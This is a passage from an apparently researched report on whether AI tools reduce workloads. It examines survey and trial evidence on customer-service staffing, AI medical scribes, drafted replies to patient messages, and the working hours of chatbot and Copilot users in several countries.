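*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 service and support leaders, 21% of whom said their organisations had cut support staff because of AI. Those organisations cut staff by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If the other 79% made no such cuts, the average cut across all the organisations is about 3.5%. This average weights all organisations equally, whatever their size, so it doesn't estimate the share of support jobs that disappeared.

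The share of organisations cutting support staff because of AI has barely changed. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and 20% reported such cuts. More of them, 55%, said they were handling more customers with the same number of staff. Hours per customer probably fell at many of those organisations, but the survey can't show whether the extra customers would have come anyway. AI also created some work, since 42% of the organisations were hiring for new AI-focused jobs.

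Companies can also shrink a support team without layoffs, by not replacing people who leave. In the survey that Gibson reports, 45% of leaders said they had frozen hiring, compared with 20% who had forced people out. If 60% of workers leave each year, a hiring freeze could shrink a team by 16.7% in three or four months. Gartner (2026) separately reports that 63% of service leaders are reducing frontline staff gradually as people leave. That is three times the share who reported cuts because of AI, perhaps because many leaders don't attribute the gradual reductions to AI, or because the surveys asked different questions.

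Companies also shift some of the hours to other work. In Gibson's article, 39% of leaders were moving support workers to other parts of the business, and 71% were moving them to different roles within support. More than half had hired specialists to help with their AI projects.

Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. So far, 7% of the surveyed organisations have rehired after earlier cuts, and 11% plan to do so within 18 months. Since 21% cut staff because of AI, at most a third of those have rehired. The prediction could still come true, but an organisation that cut 100 people and rehired five would presumably count towards it despite still having 95 fewer staff.

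*AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the organisations in the same survey got the financial return they expected from AI. This is weak evidence about workload, because it compares financial returns with expectations and doesn't measure hours worked.

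## Do AI tools for notes and patient messages save clinicians time?

American clinicians write up every visit in an electronic health record, the software that holds a patient's notes, test results, prescriptions and messages. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at five academic health systems. Clinicians who later adopted AI scribes had been spending about 7.4 hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, including about 2.7 hours on documentation. Even a modest speedup in documentation could therefore free a lot of time.

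An ambient scribe drafts the clinical note from a recording of the consultation. The clinician starts the recording, often on a phone, and talks to the patient as usual. Speech recognition transcribes the conversation, and a language model rewrites the transcript under standard headings, such as the patient's history, the examination and the plan. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Singapore General Hospital built for itself, which delivers a draft 10 to 30 seconds after the consultation ends.

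The clinician then has to read the draft, correct it and sign it. A scribe can leave out a detail, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, say clinicians must verify drugs, doses, allergies, the side of the body, which symptoms the patient reported or denied, the assessment and the plan. One doctor quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* found the tool valuable but said it "cannot create a final note product appropriate for closure and billing". The time saved is therefore the time the clinician would have spent typing minus the time spent checking.

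### What the record system's logs count

Most studies measure time with the record system's own logs. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, used a log that adds up the time a doctor spends on each activity and stops counting after five seconds without input. Typing produces constant input, but a doctor can read a paragraph for 20 seconds without touching the mouse. A log like this could therefore show a saving even if checking an AI draft took as long as typing the note.

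Tan and colleagues point out that some logs overstate the time spent on notes because they count all the time a note is open, even when the clinician is doing something else. But if a clinician edits the draft in the scribe's own app before copying it into the record, the record's log may not count that work.

Rotenstein and colleagues also define "after-hours work" broadly, as any use of the record outside scheduled patient hours or on days with no patients. A doctor who sees patients only on Monday and Tuesday and finishes the notes in the office on Wednesday morning is working after hours by this definition.

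Finally, researchers usually scale the figures to eight hours of patient time or an eight-hour day to compare clinicians with different schedules. This can create extreme values. If a clinician sees patients for one hour and spends another hour on notes, the scaled figure is eight hours of notes.

### Two randomised trials

NEJM AI published two randomised trials of AI scribes in late 2025. In one of them, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or neither for two months from November 2024. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the control group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2% less). Those with DAX spent 1.7% less (confidence interval 9.4% less to 5.9% more). *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) reports that neither product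 significantly changed after-hours work.

HealthDay reports that the time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and by 18 seconds in the control group. The tool itself therefore saved about 23 seconds per note. Without a control group, it would have appeared to save nearly twice that.

Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If the whole Nabla saving came from those visits, the tool cut the time for each of those notes by about a third. Physicians used DAX slightly more often than Nabla, so low use doesn't explain its weaker result. The difference between the products may be partly due to chance. In *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, the direct comparison favours Nabla by 7.8%, but the interval around that estimate nearly reaches zero.

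*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the other trial, which took place at the University of Wisconsin's health system. Researchers randomly assigned all 66 participants to get a scribe made by the company Abridge in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Participants had to be willing to use the technology, and they typically used it for 71% of their notes, far more than in the trial described above.

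Time spent on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day, with an interval from 10 to 33 minutes. After-hours work at first seemed to fall by more, an average of 30 minutes, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). But scaling the data to an eight-hour day had created extreme values. When the researchers removed the top 3% of observations, the fall in after-hours work shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. After a similar check, the saving on notes was still about 20 minutes.

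A researcher quoted in OncoDaily's *Karandeep Singh* puts the time saved in the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day across the three products. That is about 1.5% to 4.6% of an eight-hour day.

### Five American health systems

Rotenstein and colleagues studied a much larger group of 8,581 clinicians, but didn't randomly assign who got a scribe. Between June 2023 and August 2025, 1,809 of the clinicians got one. The difference-in-differences estimates compare these adopters with colleagues who didn't have a scribe at the time.

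Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (interval 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record overall (9.1 to 17.7) per eight hours of scheduled patient time, reductions of about 10% and 3%. After-hours work fell by 3.1 minutes, but the interval includes zero. Some alternative analyses found a significant fall, so there may be a small effect. Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week.

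Documentation is part of total record time, so if documentation fell by 16.0 minutes and the total by only 13.4, clinicians must have spent 2.6 more minutes on other tasks in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have used the time to check notes for accuracy, answer messages, deal with test results or read patients' histories. The study didn't measure which of these they did. The difference matters because checking AI drafts is extra work created by the tool, while someone had to answer the messages anyway.

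The 2.6-minute gap is weak evidence for any theory. It may also be noise, because the margin of error on the total is more than four minutes in each direction. The direction of the gap also differs between groups. Attending physicians, the fully qualified doctors who made up most of the adopters, saved 13.3 minutes of documentation but only 8.2 minutes overall. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 27.6 minutes of documentation and 39.3 minutes overall, so the time they spent on other record work seems to have fallen too.

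The differences between users are larger. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation, while the other adopters saved 9.8. Only about a third of adopters used it that much. If every adopter did, the average saving might still not reach 27.3 minutes, because clinicians probably use a scribe most when it suits their patients and their way of writing notes. Adoption was voluntary at four of the five health systems, which could also make the estimates too high. But the most reliable estimates cover only the first five months, and clinicians may get faster with practice.

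### Why a 69% cut becomes 10%

The largest reported saving comes from a simulation. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine family doctors in Toronto seeing researchers who played patients, twice with an AI scribe and twice without. The scribe cut documentation from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, a reduction of 69%.

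| Study | Change in documentation time | Change in a broader measure |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues: simulated visits | −69% | Whole visit 62 seconds shorter, not significant |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues: emergency department | −28% | 57 fewer seconds in the record per patient |
| Tan and colleagues: outpatient clinics in Singapore | −15% | 0.6 fewer minutes per patient, not significant |
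| Rotenstein and colleagues: five US health systems | −10% | −3% in total record time |
| Lukac and colleagues: randomised trial | −9.5% with Nabla, −1.7% with DAX (not significant) | No significant change in after-hours work |

The figures decline down the table partly because the studies counted different visits. The first three measured visits in which the clinician used the scribe, while the last two measured all visits by clinicians who had access to it, including the many in which they didn't use it. The second kind of figure is more useful to an employer deciding whether it needs fewer clinician hours.

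How documentation is defined explains much of the rest. Murray and colleagues counted typing, handwriting and pasting, but not reading the draft or waiting for it. Doctors with the scribe spent about 228 fewer seconds typing and writing, but they scrolled for 40 seconds instead of 10 and waited 29 seconds for the draft. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds, although the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The whole visit was only 62 seconds shorter (861 seconds instead of 923), so other activities took up most of the time saved on typing and writing. Even the 62-second difference may come from practice, since the doctors always did a visit without the scribe before the matching one with it.

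Preiksaitis and colleagues studied 100 doctors in Stanford's emergency department, who chose when to use an AI scribe across 10,344 patient visits. When they used it, they spent 72.6 fewer seconds on documentation during the shift but 9.1 more seconds after it. They tended to use it with younger and less urgent patients, and 30% of the visits with a scribe were by video, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers adjusted for these differences and also checked tasks that a scribe shouldn't affect, such as ordering tests. Time on those tasks changed little, which makes it less likely that easier cases explain the time saved.

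Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that a doctor who used the scribe for 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes. But doctors used it for only 18.2% of patients. At that rate, the saving is about 4.4 minutes per shift, or about 3.4 minutes when measured by total record time.

In the Singapore study, observers sat in the room and timed the clinicians, which avoids the problems with logs. Tan and colleagues compared 78 consultations with the hospital's scribe and 91 without it, all by the same nine clinicians. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe, including reviewing the draft and copying it into the record, and 5.3 minutes without it. Total time per patient, including preparation and notes, was 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 minutes without it.

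Tan and colleagues conclude that scribes shift clinicians' effort towards patients but don't let them see patients faster. Their data can't really establish the second claim. Total time fell by an estimated 0.6 minutes, nearly as much as the 0.8 minutes saved on documentation, but consultations vary so much in length that the fall isn't statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from 2.6 minutes less to 1.4 minutes more). The nine clinicians were also experienced users who chose which of their sessions were observed, so the 15% may be higher than a typical user would get.

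Early studies of these tools give similar results when they have a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation covering 3,442 physicians. Time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users. The scribe users' time therefore fell by only 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, more per visit.

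Pooled results also show a reduction in documentation time, of 0.72 standard deviations with an interval that excludes zero (cited in Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*). But the studies differ so much in what they count as documentation that their average doesn't mean very much.

### Clinicians feel less strain even when they save little time

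The two trials' results are more consistent on strain than on time. Lukac and colleagues gave physicians a questionnaire on burnout, stress and working conditions, scored from 10 to 50. Compared with the control group, scores improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla, even though only the Nabla group had saved a measurable amount of time. This is good evidence that the relief doesn't depend on logged time savings.

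In the Wisconsin trial, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 20%. The share of participants with high work exhaustion was 56% without the scribe and 35% with it. Participants' sense of professional fulfilment rose slightly, but the increase did not meet the trial's standard for significance.

Everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people pleased with a new tool may give more positive answers about work in general. Random assignment doesn't remove that problem. Lukac and colleagues say their findings on well-being need confirmation in larger trials.

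Studies without a control group are even less reliable, and their results are mixed. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change.

If the relief is real, it probably comes from what clinicians do during the visit. In Singapore, they looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without it. Going by the averages, they looked elsewhere for about two and a half minutes instead of three and a half. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten of the Wisconsin participants, who described concentrating better on the patient and having less to keep in their heads. Correcting a draft is presumably also less tiring than reconstructing a conversation from memory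 at the end of the day, even if it takes almost as long.

Rebecca Mishuris, the five-site study's senior author, also says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are unlikely to fully account for the changes in burnout that earlier studies found.

Clinicians may mistake the lower effort for saved time, much as METR's developers seem to have done. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week on record work outside clinic time. In the logs, the heaviest users, who should have saved the most, saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures measure different things, so they don't have to match.

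Less strain could still reduce an organisation's workload if it keeps people from quitting. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin interviewees said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the scribe. Their answers don't show that turnover fell, and a trial of two to six months is too short to show it.

### The human scribes whose work disappeared

Before AI scribes, some clinicians had human scribes, who sat in the room or listened remotely and wrote the notes. Studies that measure only clinicians' time leave out the human scribes' hours.

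After the Wisconsin trial, the health system expanded its AI scribe to 556 clinicians. The number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and Afshar and Baumann put the reduction in costs at $4.4 million. If that is a year's spending and a human scribe costs $25 an hour, it would cover about 176,000 hours of scribes' work. The 556 clinicians would together save about 37,000 hours a year if each saved 20 minutes a day for 200 days. Both totals rest on guesses, and part of the $4.4 million presumably paid for the scribe companies' overheads and profits. Even so, most of the reduction in human work may have been among scribes, which the trial didn't measure.

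AI scribes may shift some of the human scribes' work to doctors. Wolfe and Welsh cite a pilot in one emergency department that compared the two. For adult patients, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. The 1.8 minutes doesn't include the human scribe's own time, so AI scribes could still reduce the hospital's total staff hours. But doctors who lost a human scribe would have more work, and their time costs more than a scribe's.

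Other organisations use AI and human scribes together. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a programme in Massachusetts in which AI drafts the note, and a remote human scribe then reviews it, finalises it and enters it in the record. A study of such a programme could find that clinicians save a lot of time because the scribe does most of the checking, so the scribe's hours should be included in the total workload.

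### Some of the saved time becomes extra visits

None of the five health systems required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, but adopters saw 0.49 (1.7%) more a week. Wolfe and Welsh cite a larger estimate by Holmgren and colleagues, who followed 1,565 physicians and found 0.80 more visits a week.

Extra visits can use up much of the time saved. Clinicians in the five-site study saw about 28 patients a week before they adopted the scribe. Assuming each visit takes half an hour, they had 14 hours of scheduled patient time a week, so saving 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours comes to about 23 minutes a week. Half an extra visit a week would take 15 of those minutes. A clinician who fits the extra patient into a cancelled appointment doesn't work extra time, but the added visits still help explain why adopters' working days didn't get noticeably shorter.

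The extra visits are worth something to patients. Across 1,809 adopters, 0.49 extra visits each comes to nearly 900 a week. The study doesn't show whether those patients would otherwise have waited longer, gone elsewhere or not sought care at all.

Scribes could also raise billing without extra visits. American insurers pay more for visits that involve more complex decisions, and the note has to justify the higher charge. A scribe that records every problem the patient mentioned may let a clinician bill the same appointment at a higher level. The health system would then earn more from insurers and patients without reducing anyone's workload.

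Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that a scribe brought in an extra $167 per clinician per month at Medicare's rates, and say that part of this may come from higher-level billing. Holmgren and colleagues estimate a gain of about $3,044 per physician per year. Dividing each estimate by the number of extra visits gives about $79 and $73 per visit. That is roughly what Medicare pays for a routine follow-up, so the extra visits could account for nearly all the extra money. These are averages, though, and some clinicians may have billed more per visit while others added lower-paid visits.

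Holmgren and colleagues also found that insurers didn't reject more claims. This is only mildly reassuring, because insurers can't reject overbilling they don't notice. In Wisconsin, professional coders scored how well notes supported the diagnoses on the final bill. Notes written with AI averaged 6.87 out of 10, and other notes averaged 5.94. Better-supported diagnoses might lead to larger bills or only to fewer disputes, and the scores don't show which. The earlier studies that Kanaparthy and colleagues reviewed found no change in billing.

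An editorial published with the five-site study warns against using extra visits to justify the cost of scribes. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports the editorial's concern that health systems will squander the saved time on more visits instead of better care. A manager could reply that an extra visit is better care for a patient who has waited two months for an appointment, but filling the saved time with visits doesn't let the clinician go home earlier.

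### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Notes are only part of the paperwork. Wolfe and Welsh cite a study of 141 primary care doctors whose time on their electronic inbox rose by 14 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments between the years before the pandemic and 2022–2023. That increase was about as large as the total time that scribes later saved in the five-site study.

In many of these messages, patients ask about a symptom, a test result or a prescription. Health systems have tried having a language model draft the replies. The clinician opens the message, sees the draft, and can edit and send it or write a new reply.

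Two 2024 studies tested AI-drafted replies to patient messages in working clinics, using models from 2023. Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues at the University of California San Diego found that doctors with drafts spent about 22% more time reading and sent replies about 18% longer, but didn't reply any faster. Patricia Garcia and colleagues at Stanford found that clinicians used the drafts for only about a fifth of messages and spent as much time reading and writing as before, although they reported less burden and exhaustion.

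Low use can explain why drafts save no time, because clinicians have to look at each draft before deciding whether to use it. Suppose, as an invented example, that looking takes ten seconds and a usable draft saves 40 seconds of writing. If one draft in five is usable, the average saving is eight seconds per message, which is less than the ten seconds spent looking. The clinician breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Clinicians can therefore like the drafts that work and still not get through their inbox any sooner.

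Good chatbot answers aren't enough to show that AI drafts save clinicians time. Haimovich and Fazel describe a study in which health professionals compared chatbot and physician answers to 195 questions from a public forum and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of evaluations. But the chatbot's answers were much longer, the raters weren't the patients who had asked, and nobody had to check the answers against a medical record before sending them. Haimovich and Fazel think such results justify only small, supervised trials in which a clinician reviews every draft.

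Newer models presumably write usable drafts more often than 2023 models did, so the two clinic studies are a poor guide to what current tools can do. In the invented example, a tool whose drafts were usable half the time would save ten seconds per message, or five minutes a day for a clinician who answers 30 messages. A trial would also need to count patients' follow-up messages, which are the equivalent of repeat contacts in customer support.

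## Do people who use AI at work end up working fewer hours?

Few people who use AI at work seem to end up working fewer paid hours. Many save time, and some have an easier day as a result, but most say they spend the saved time on other work. The strongest evidence comes from Denmark, where two economists compared what workers said about AI with the hours and pay in official records.

### Two years of Danish records

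Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers, software developers, office clerks and support workers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2024 and got about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. Denmark's statistics office linked each response to monthly records of that person's hours, earnings and occupation, up to December 2024.

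About 43% of employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots, and only about 6% banned them. Among workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% had used one for work and 7% used one daily. The figures were 93% and 28% among workers whose employers encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and trained their staff. In that group, 19% said they saved more than an hour a day, which is over 13% of a standard Danish working day.

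When Humlum and Vestergaard asked users what they did with the time, 85% said they put it into other job tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same tasks that the chatbot had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. (The figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently give more than one answer.)

Some work exists only because of chatbots. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks at workplaces that promoted AI, compared with about 8% at workplaces that didn't. Around 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy. Checking AI output for quality or compliance with rules was involved in 35%, and fitting the tools into the workplace, for example by writing usage policies, in 26%. Even among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% said that chatbots had given them more work. The figure was 10% among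 teachers, largely because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI. These percentages don't measure how many hours the new work takes.

Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to test whether chatbots changed people's hours. They compared users with non-users in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, adjusting for age, gender and experience. In the records, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned that much more before the release.

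Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable change in hours or earnings. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, which is about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. They also found no effect among daily users or among people who said they saved more than an hour a day. If everyone who reported saving that much time had gone home an hour earlier and their employers had recorded it, the drop would have been easy to detect.

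### What the Danish result can't rule out

The study can only rule out changes in hours larger than 2%, so it can't detect a small cut. Suppose users save 3% of their time on average and take a tenth of that as time off. Their hours would fall by 0.3%, or about seven minutes a week, and the study would find no effect. The study does show that users weren't turning large time savings into shorter paid weeks.

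The comparison would also miss any change that affected users and non-users equally. Humlum and Vestergaard think this is unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of the economy's hours and earnings. In addition, 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

The method can detect some changes. By December 2024, chatbot users had switched occupations more often than non-users, and their hours in their newest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. Users who switched tended to move into better-paid work, but too few switched to raise users' average earnings.

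The most serious limitation is that the records stop two years after ChatGPT's release, when most of the tools were chatbots that answered one request at a time and many employers were still learning to use them. *The use of AI is increasing* (Elbrønd, 2026) reports that professional use of generative AI in Denmark rose from just under 24% in October 2023 to just over 56% in December 2025. The records are therefore strong evidence about early chatbots but weak evidence about the agents people use at the end of 2026.

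### In Korea, the working day got lighter

Suh and Oh asked Korean workers about their active working time, which leaves out breaks and idle time. They found that it fell by 3.8% among AI users, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. This could happen even if official hours in Korea stayed the same, as they did in Denmark.

Few users were close to that average. About half saved almost nothing, a small group saved more than 20%, and some said their work now took longer. On average, the task that AI sped up most accounted for about 70% of a user's total saving. People with less experience saved more, by about 1.9 percentage points for every 20 years' difference in experience.

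Suh and Oh's figures only partly support their view that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. Among users, the share of time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. If users stayed at work as long as before and were active for 80% to 90% of that time, a 3.8% fall in active time should have raised the share by 3.0 to 3.4 points. Some users may have gone home earlier, or more than half of the saved time may have gone into work that the questions about main tasks missed.

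The Danish survey suggests an even smaller increase in leisure, since fewer than one in ten users reported taking more. Koreans may rest more than Danes, but the surveys also used different questions. Danish respondents had to say directly what they did with the time they saved, and some may not have wanted to admit to longer breaks.

The Korean answers about output are also hard to interpret. 36% of users said they produced less than before they had AI. This share is surprisingly large for a tool that saves time on average, and some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

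Saving time seems to make people happier at work even if they produce no more. Among users with the same change in output, those who saved an extra 10% of their time reported that their job satisfaction rose about 0.4 points more, on a scale from −5 to 5. That would benefit workers, but it doesn't reduce the number of people an employer has to pay.

### A randomised trial of Microsoft Copilot

In both the Danish and the Korean data, people chose whether to use AI. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) avoided this self-selection by randomly assigning Microsoft 365 Copilot to about half of 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Copilot puts a language model inside the programs people already use for email, meetings and documents. The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024, and each firm took part for six months. Three of the four researchers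 work for Microsoft, whose software recorded what participants did.

| Weekly measure | Average before the trial | Effect of getting Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours |
| Time on email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | No significant change |
| Time in video meetings | 5.2 hours | No significant change |
| Time in Word, among regular Word users | 1.6 hours | No significant change |
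| Documents completed, among regular Word users | 0.76 | No significant change |

These effects are averages for everyone who was offered Copilot, including people who hardly used it. The average participant with access used it in only 41% of weeks. People who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week on email. In a November 2025 revision, Dillon and colleagues report that the 80% of participants with access who used the tool saved two hours a week in the second half of the trial.

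People answered about as many emails as before, so they seem to have done the same work in less time. The size of the saving is less certain because, if someone reads an email and opens another ten minutes later, the software counts the gap as time on email. Copilot users dealt with their email in fewer sessions, so part of the measured saving may come from fewer gaps.

The trial can't show how participants used the time they saved, though they didn't spend it in meetings or Word. Those with Copilot gained 1.4 hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, which is any block of at least 30 minutes in the working day with no email activity. But someone could spend such a block writing a budget, making phone calls or taking a break. Participants with Copilot also spent about 18 fewer minutes a week on email outside working hours, which is the best sign of a shorter working day.

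Dillon and colleagues think email changed and meetings didn't because people can change how they handle email on their own, but need everyone in a meeting to agree to shorten it. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so teams had little reason to change their habits. Changes were not significantly larger in teams where more people had the tool, but even in those teams only 37% of colleagues had it on average. Meetings might change at a company that gives Copilot to everyone, but this trial couldn't have detected that.

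### A British government department checked what people produced

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) combines diaries with a small test of people's work. The department gave Copilot to 1,000 staff for three months in late 2024. For one week, 300 of them recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

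The evaluators then made two corrections that surveys of time savings often leave out. They counted as a loss any time people spent on Copilot output they didn't use, and any time they spent on tasks they took on only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved after both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
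| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Weighted by how often each type of task appeared in the diaries, the average saving falls from about 63 minutes per use to about 27 after the corrections. The second correction is right for measuring workload because the department would not otherwise have spent hours on the extra analysis, even though such analysis can be worth having.

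The corrected savings still come to about two hours a week for each person who kept a diary, or roughly 25 minutes a day. Horton (2025), in *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reports 26 minutes a day from a trial with 20,000 staff across 12 government organisations. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports 19 minutes a day at the Department for Work and Pensions. The diary figure may be too high for the Department for Business and Trade as a whole, because only about a third of people with Copilot returned a usable diary, and 82% of those had volunteered for the trial.

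To check the diaries, the evaluators watched 11 people do short tasks. Six people used Copilot and five did not. An analyst then scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
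| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

With so few people, a single slow or careless participant could account for any of these differences, but the test is still a useful check on the diaries. People making slides with Copilot finished almost eight minutes sooner, but somebody would have had to correct the slides before using them. Data analysis had one of the largest savings reported in the diaries, yet Copilot users in the test took longer on it and made more mistakes.

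The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity, though it collected little data on this. In interviews, colleagues who didn't have Copilot said they hadn't noticed its users becoming more productive. Some users said they spent the time they saved on more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunch.

### Some users' days get fuller or longer

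AI can also make people busier without a manager asking them to do more. In her interview with Counts, Ye explains how this can happen at a company like the 200-person technology firm she studied with Ranganathan. AI makes it easy to start a task, so people volunteer for more, and at first the extra work feels exciting. Others come to expect the higher output. The extra effort then becomes part of the job, and people have to do still more to stand out.

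When employees talked about working with AI in the moment, they described momentum and a sense of being able to do more, but some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. Employees could therefore give much more positive answers in a survey about their last task than in one about the last few months.

Ye and Ranganathan's study had no comparison group, and the employees in it had broad access to AI tools, which may have made the effects stronger than they would be elsewhere. The software company that set out to double its output saw only small rises in active days and off-hours work.

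The largest reported difference in hours comes from ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks employees' activity. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports the company's analysis of 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. Groups of AI users had average workdays of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, versus 7.6 hours for non-users. These figures measure the span of the workday, not the time spent actively working.

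Heavy AI users did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users. But work outside scheduled hours made up almost the same share of the workday for heavy users (32.3%) as for non-users (31.9%), so heavy users seem to have worked longer days overall. Their stretches of uninterrupted work averaged 38 minutes, compared with 48 for light users.

Busy people may use AI more, and ActivTrak's definition of heavy users makes this problem worse. Heavy users must use AI for more than 45 minutes a day, in at least five sessions. That is much easier for someone who spends nine hours at a computer than for someone who spends six, so heavy users would probably have longer days even if AI had no effect on hours.

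An earlier ActivTrak report shows how unreliable this kind of data can be. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the report found that email activity rose by 104% after people started using AI. In the randomised Copilot trial, time on email fell by 11%. The measures and tools differ, but a before-and-after comparison also attributes to AI the effects of anything else that changed, such as a promotion or a busier project. The same report found that the average workday had shortened by 2%, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes.

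*AI and the Extended Workday*, by Wei Jiang and colleagues, compares occupations by how exposed they are to AI. Its results therefore don't depend on who chooses to use AI, but exposed occupations may differ from others in many other ways. Its time diaries, mostly from before ChatGPT, can also include unpaid work at home, which payroll records miss. That could be one reason Jiang and colleagues found longer working days while Humlum and Vestergaard found no change.

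### Why saved time rarely becomes time off

Most employees are paid for their time. Suppose someone has a contract for 37 hours a week and AI saves her two of them. If she is salaried, she needs her manager's permission to leave early. If she is paid by the hour, leaving early costs her two hours' pay. In both cases, asking to leave shows her manager that the job now takes 35 hours. It is safer to work more slowly or start on something else.

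Whether a worker who finishes sooner rests or takes on more work probably depends on how her employer sets her work. If she has a fixed amount to do each week, she can finish it and relax, which is how Suh and Oh explain the extra leisure in Korea. If her work arrives in a queue, she gets the next item as soon as she finishes the last. A support worker whose software assigns chats this way has little chance to rest, even if AI suggestions speed up her work.

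Managers can also raise targets. A manager who learns that a report now takes three hours instead of five can ask for more reports. Workers who expect this have a reason to keep quiet about how much time they save, so a real saving might never appear in the organisation's plans.

A freelancer who charges a fixed price per job is in a better position, at least at first. If AI halves the time a translation takes, the translator can stop early or take on twice as many jobs. But clients may learn that the work takes less time and offer less for it, and some may do it themselves with a chatbot.

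Jiang and colleagues argue that working days lengthen most where workers have too little bargaining power to keep the benefits of higher productivity, which go to employers or customers instead. They also find a larger increase in hours where AI makes it easier to monitor people's work.

Danish workers don't seem to have received higher pay either. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 97.7% of chatbot users said the tools had not affected their earnings. The researchers suggest that some people may accept the same pay because AI makes their work easier or more interesting. They also say workers may overestimate how much they gain from chatbots, as the developers in METR's study did. In that case, the time savings would be smaller than the surveys imply.

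An employer could let staff keep the time AI saves, for example by shortening the working week at full pay. The Danish records contain no sign that this had happened on a noticeable scale by the end of 2024.

### Have employers cut jobs instead?

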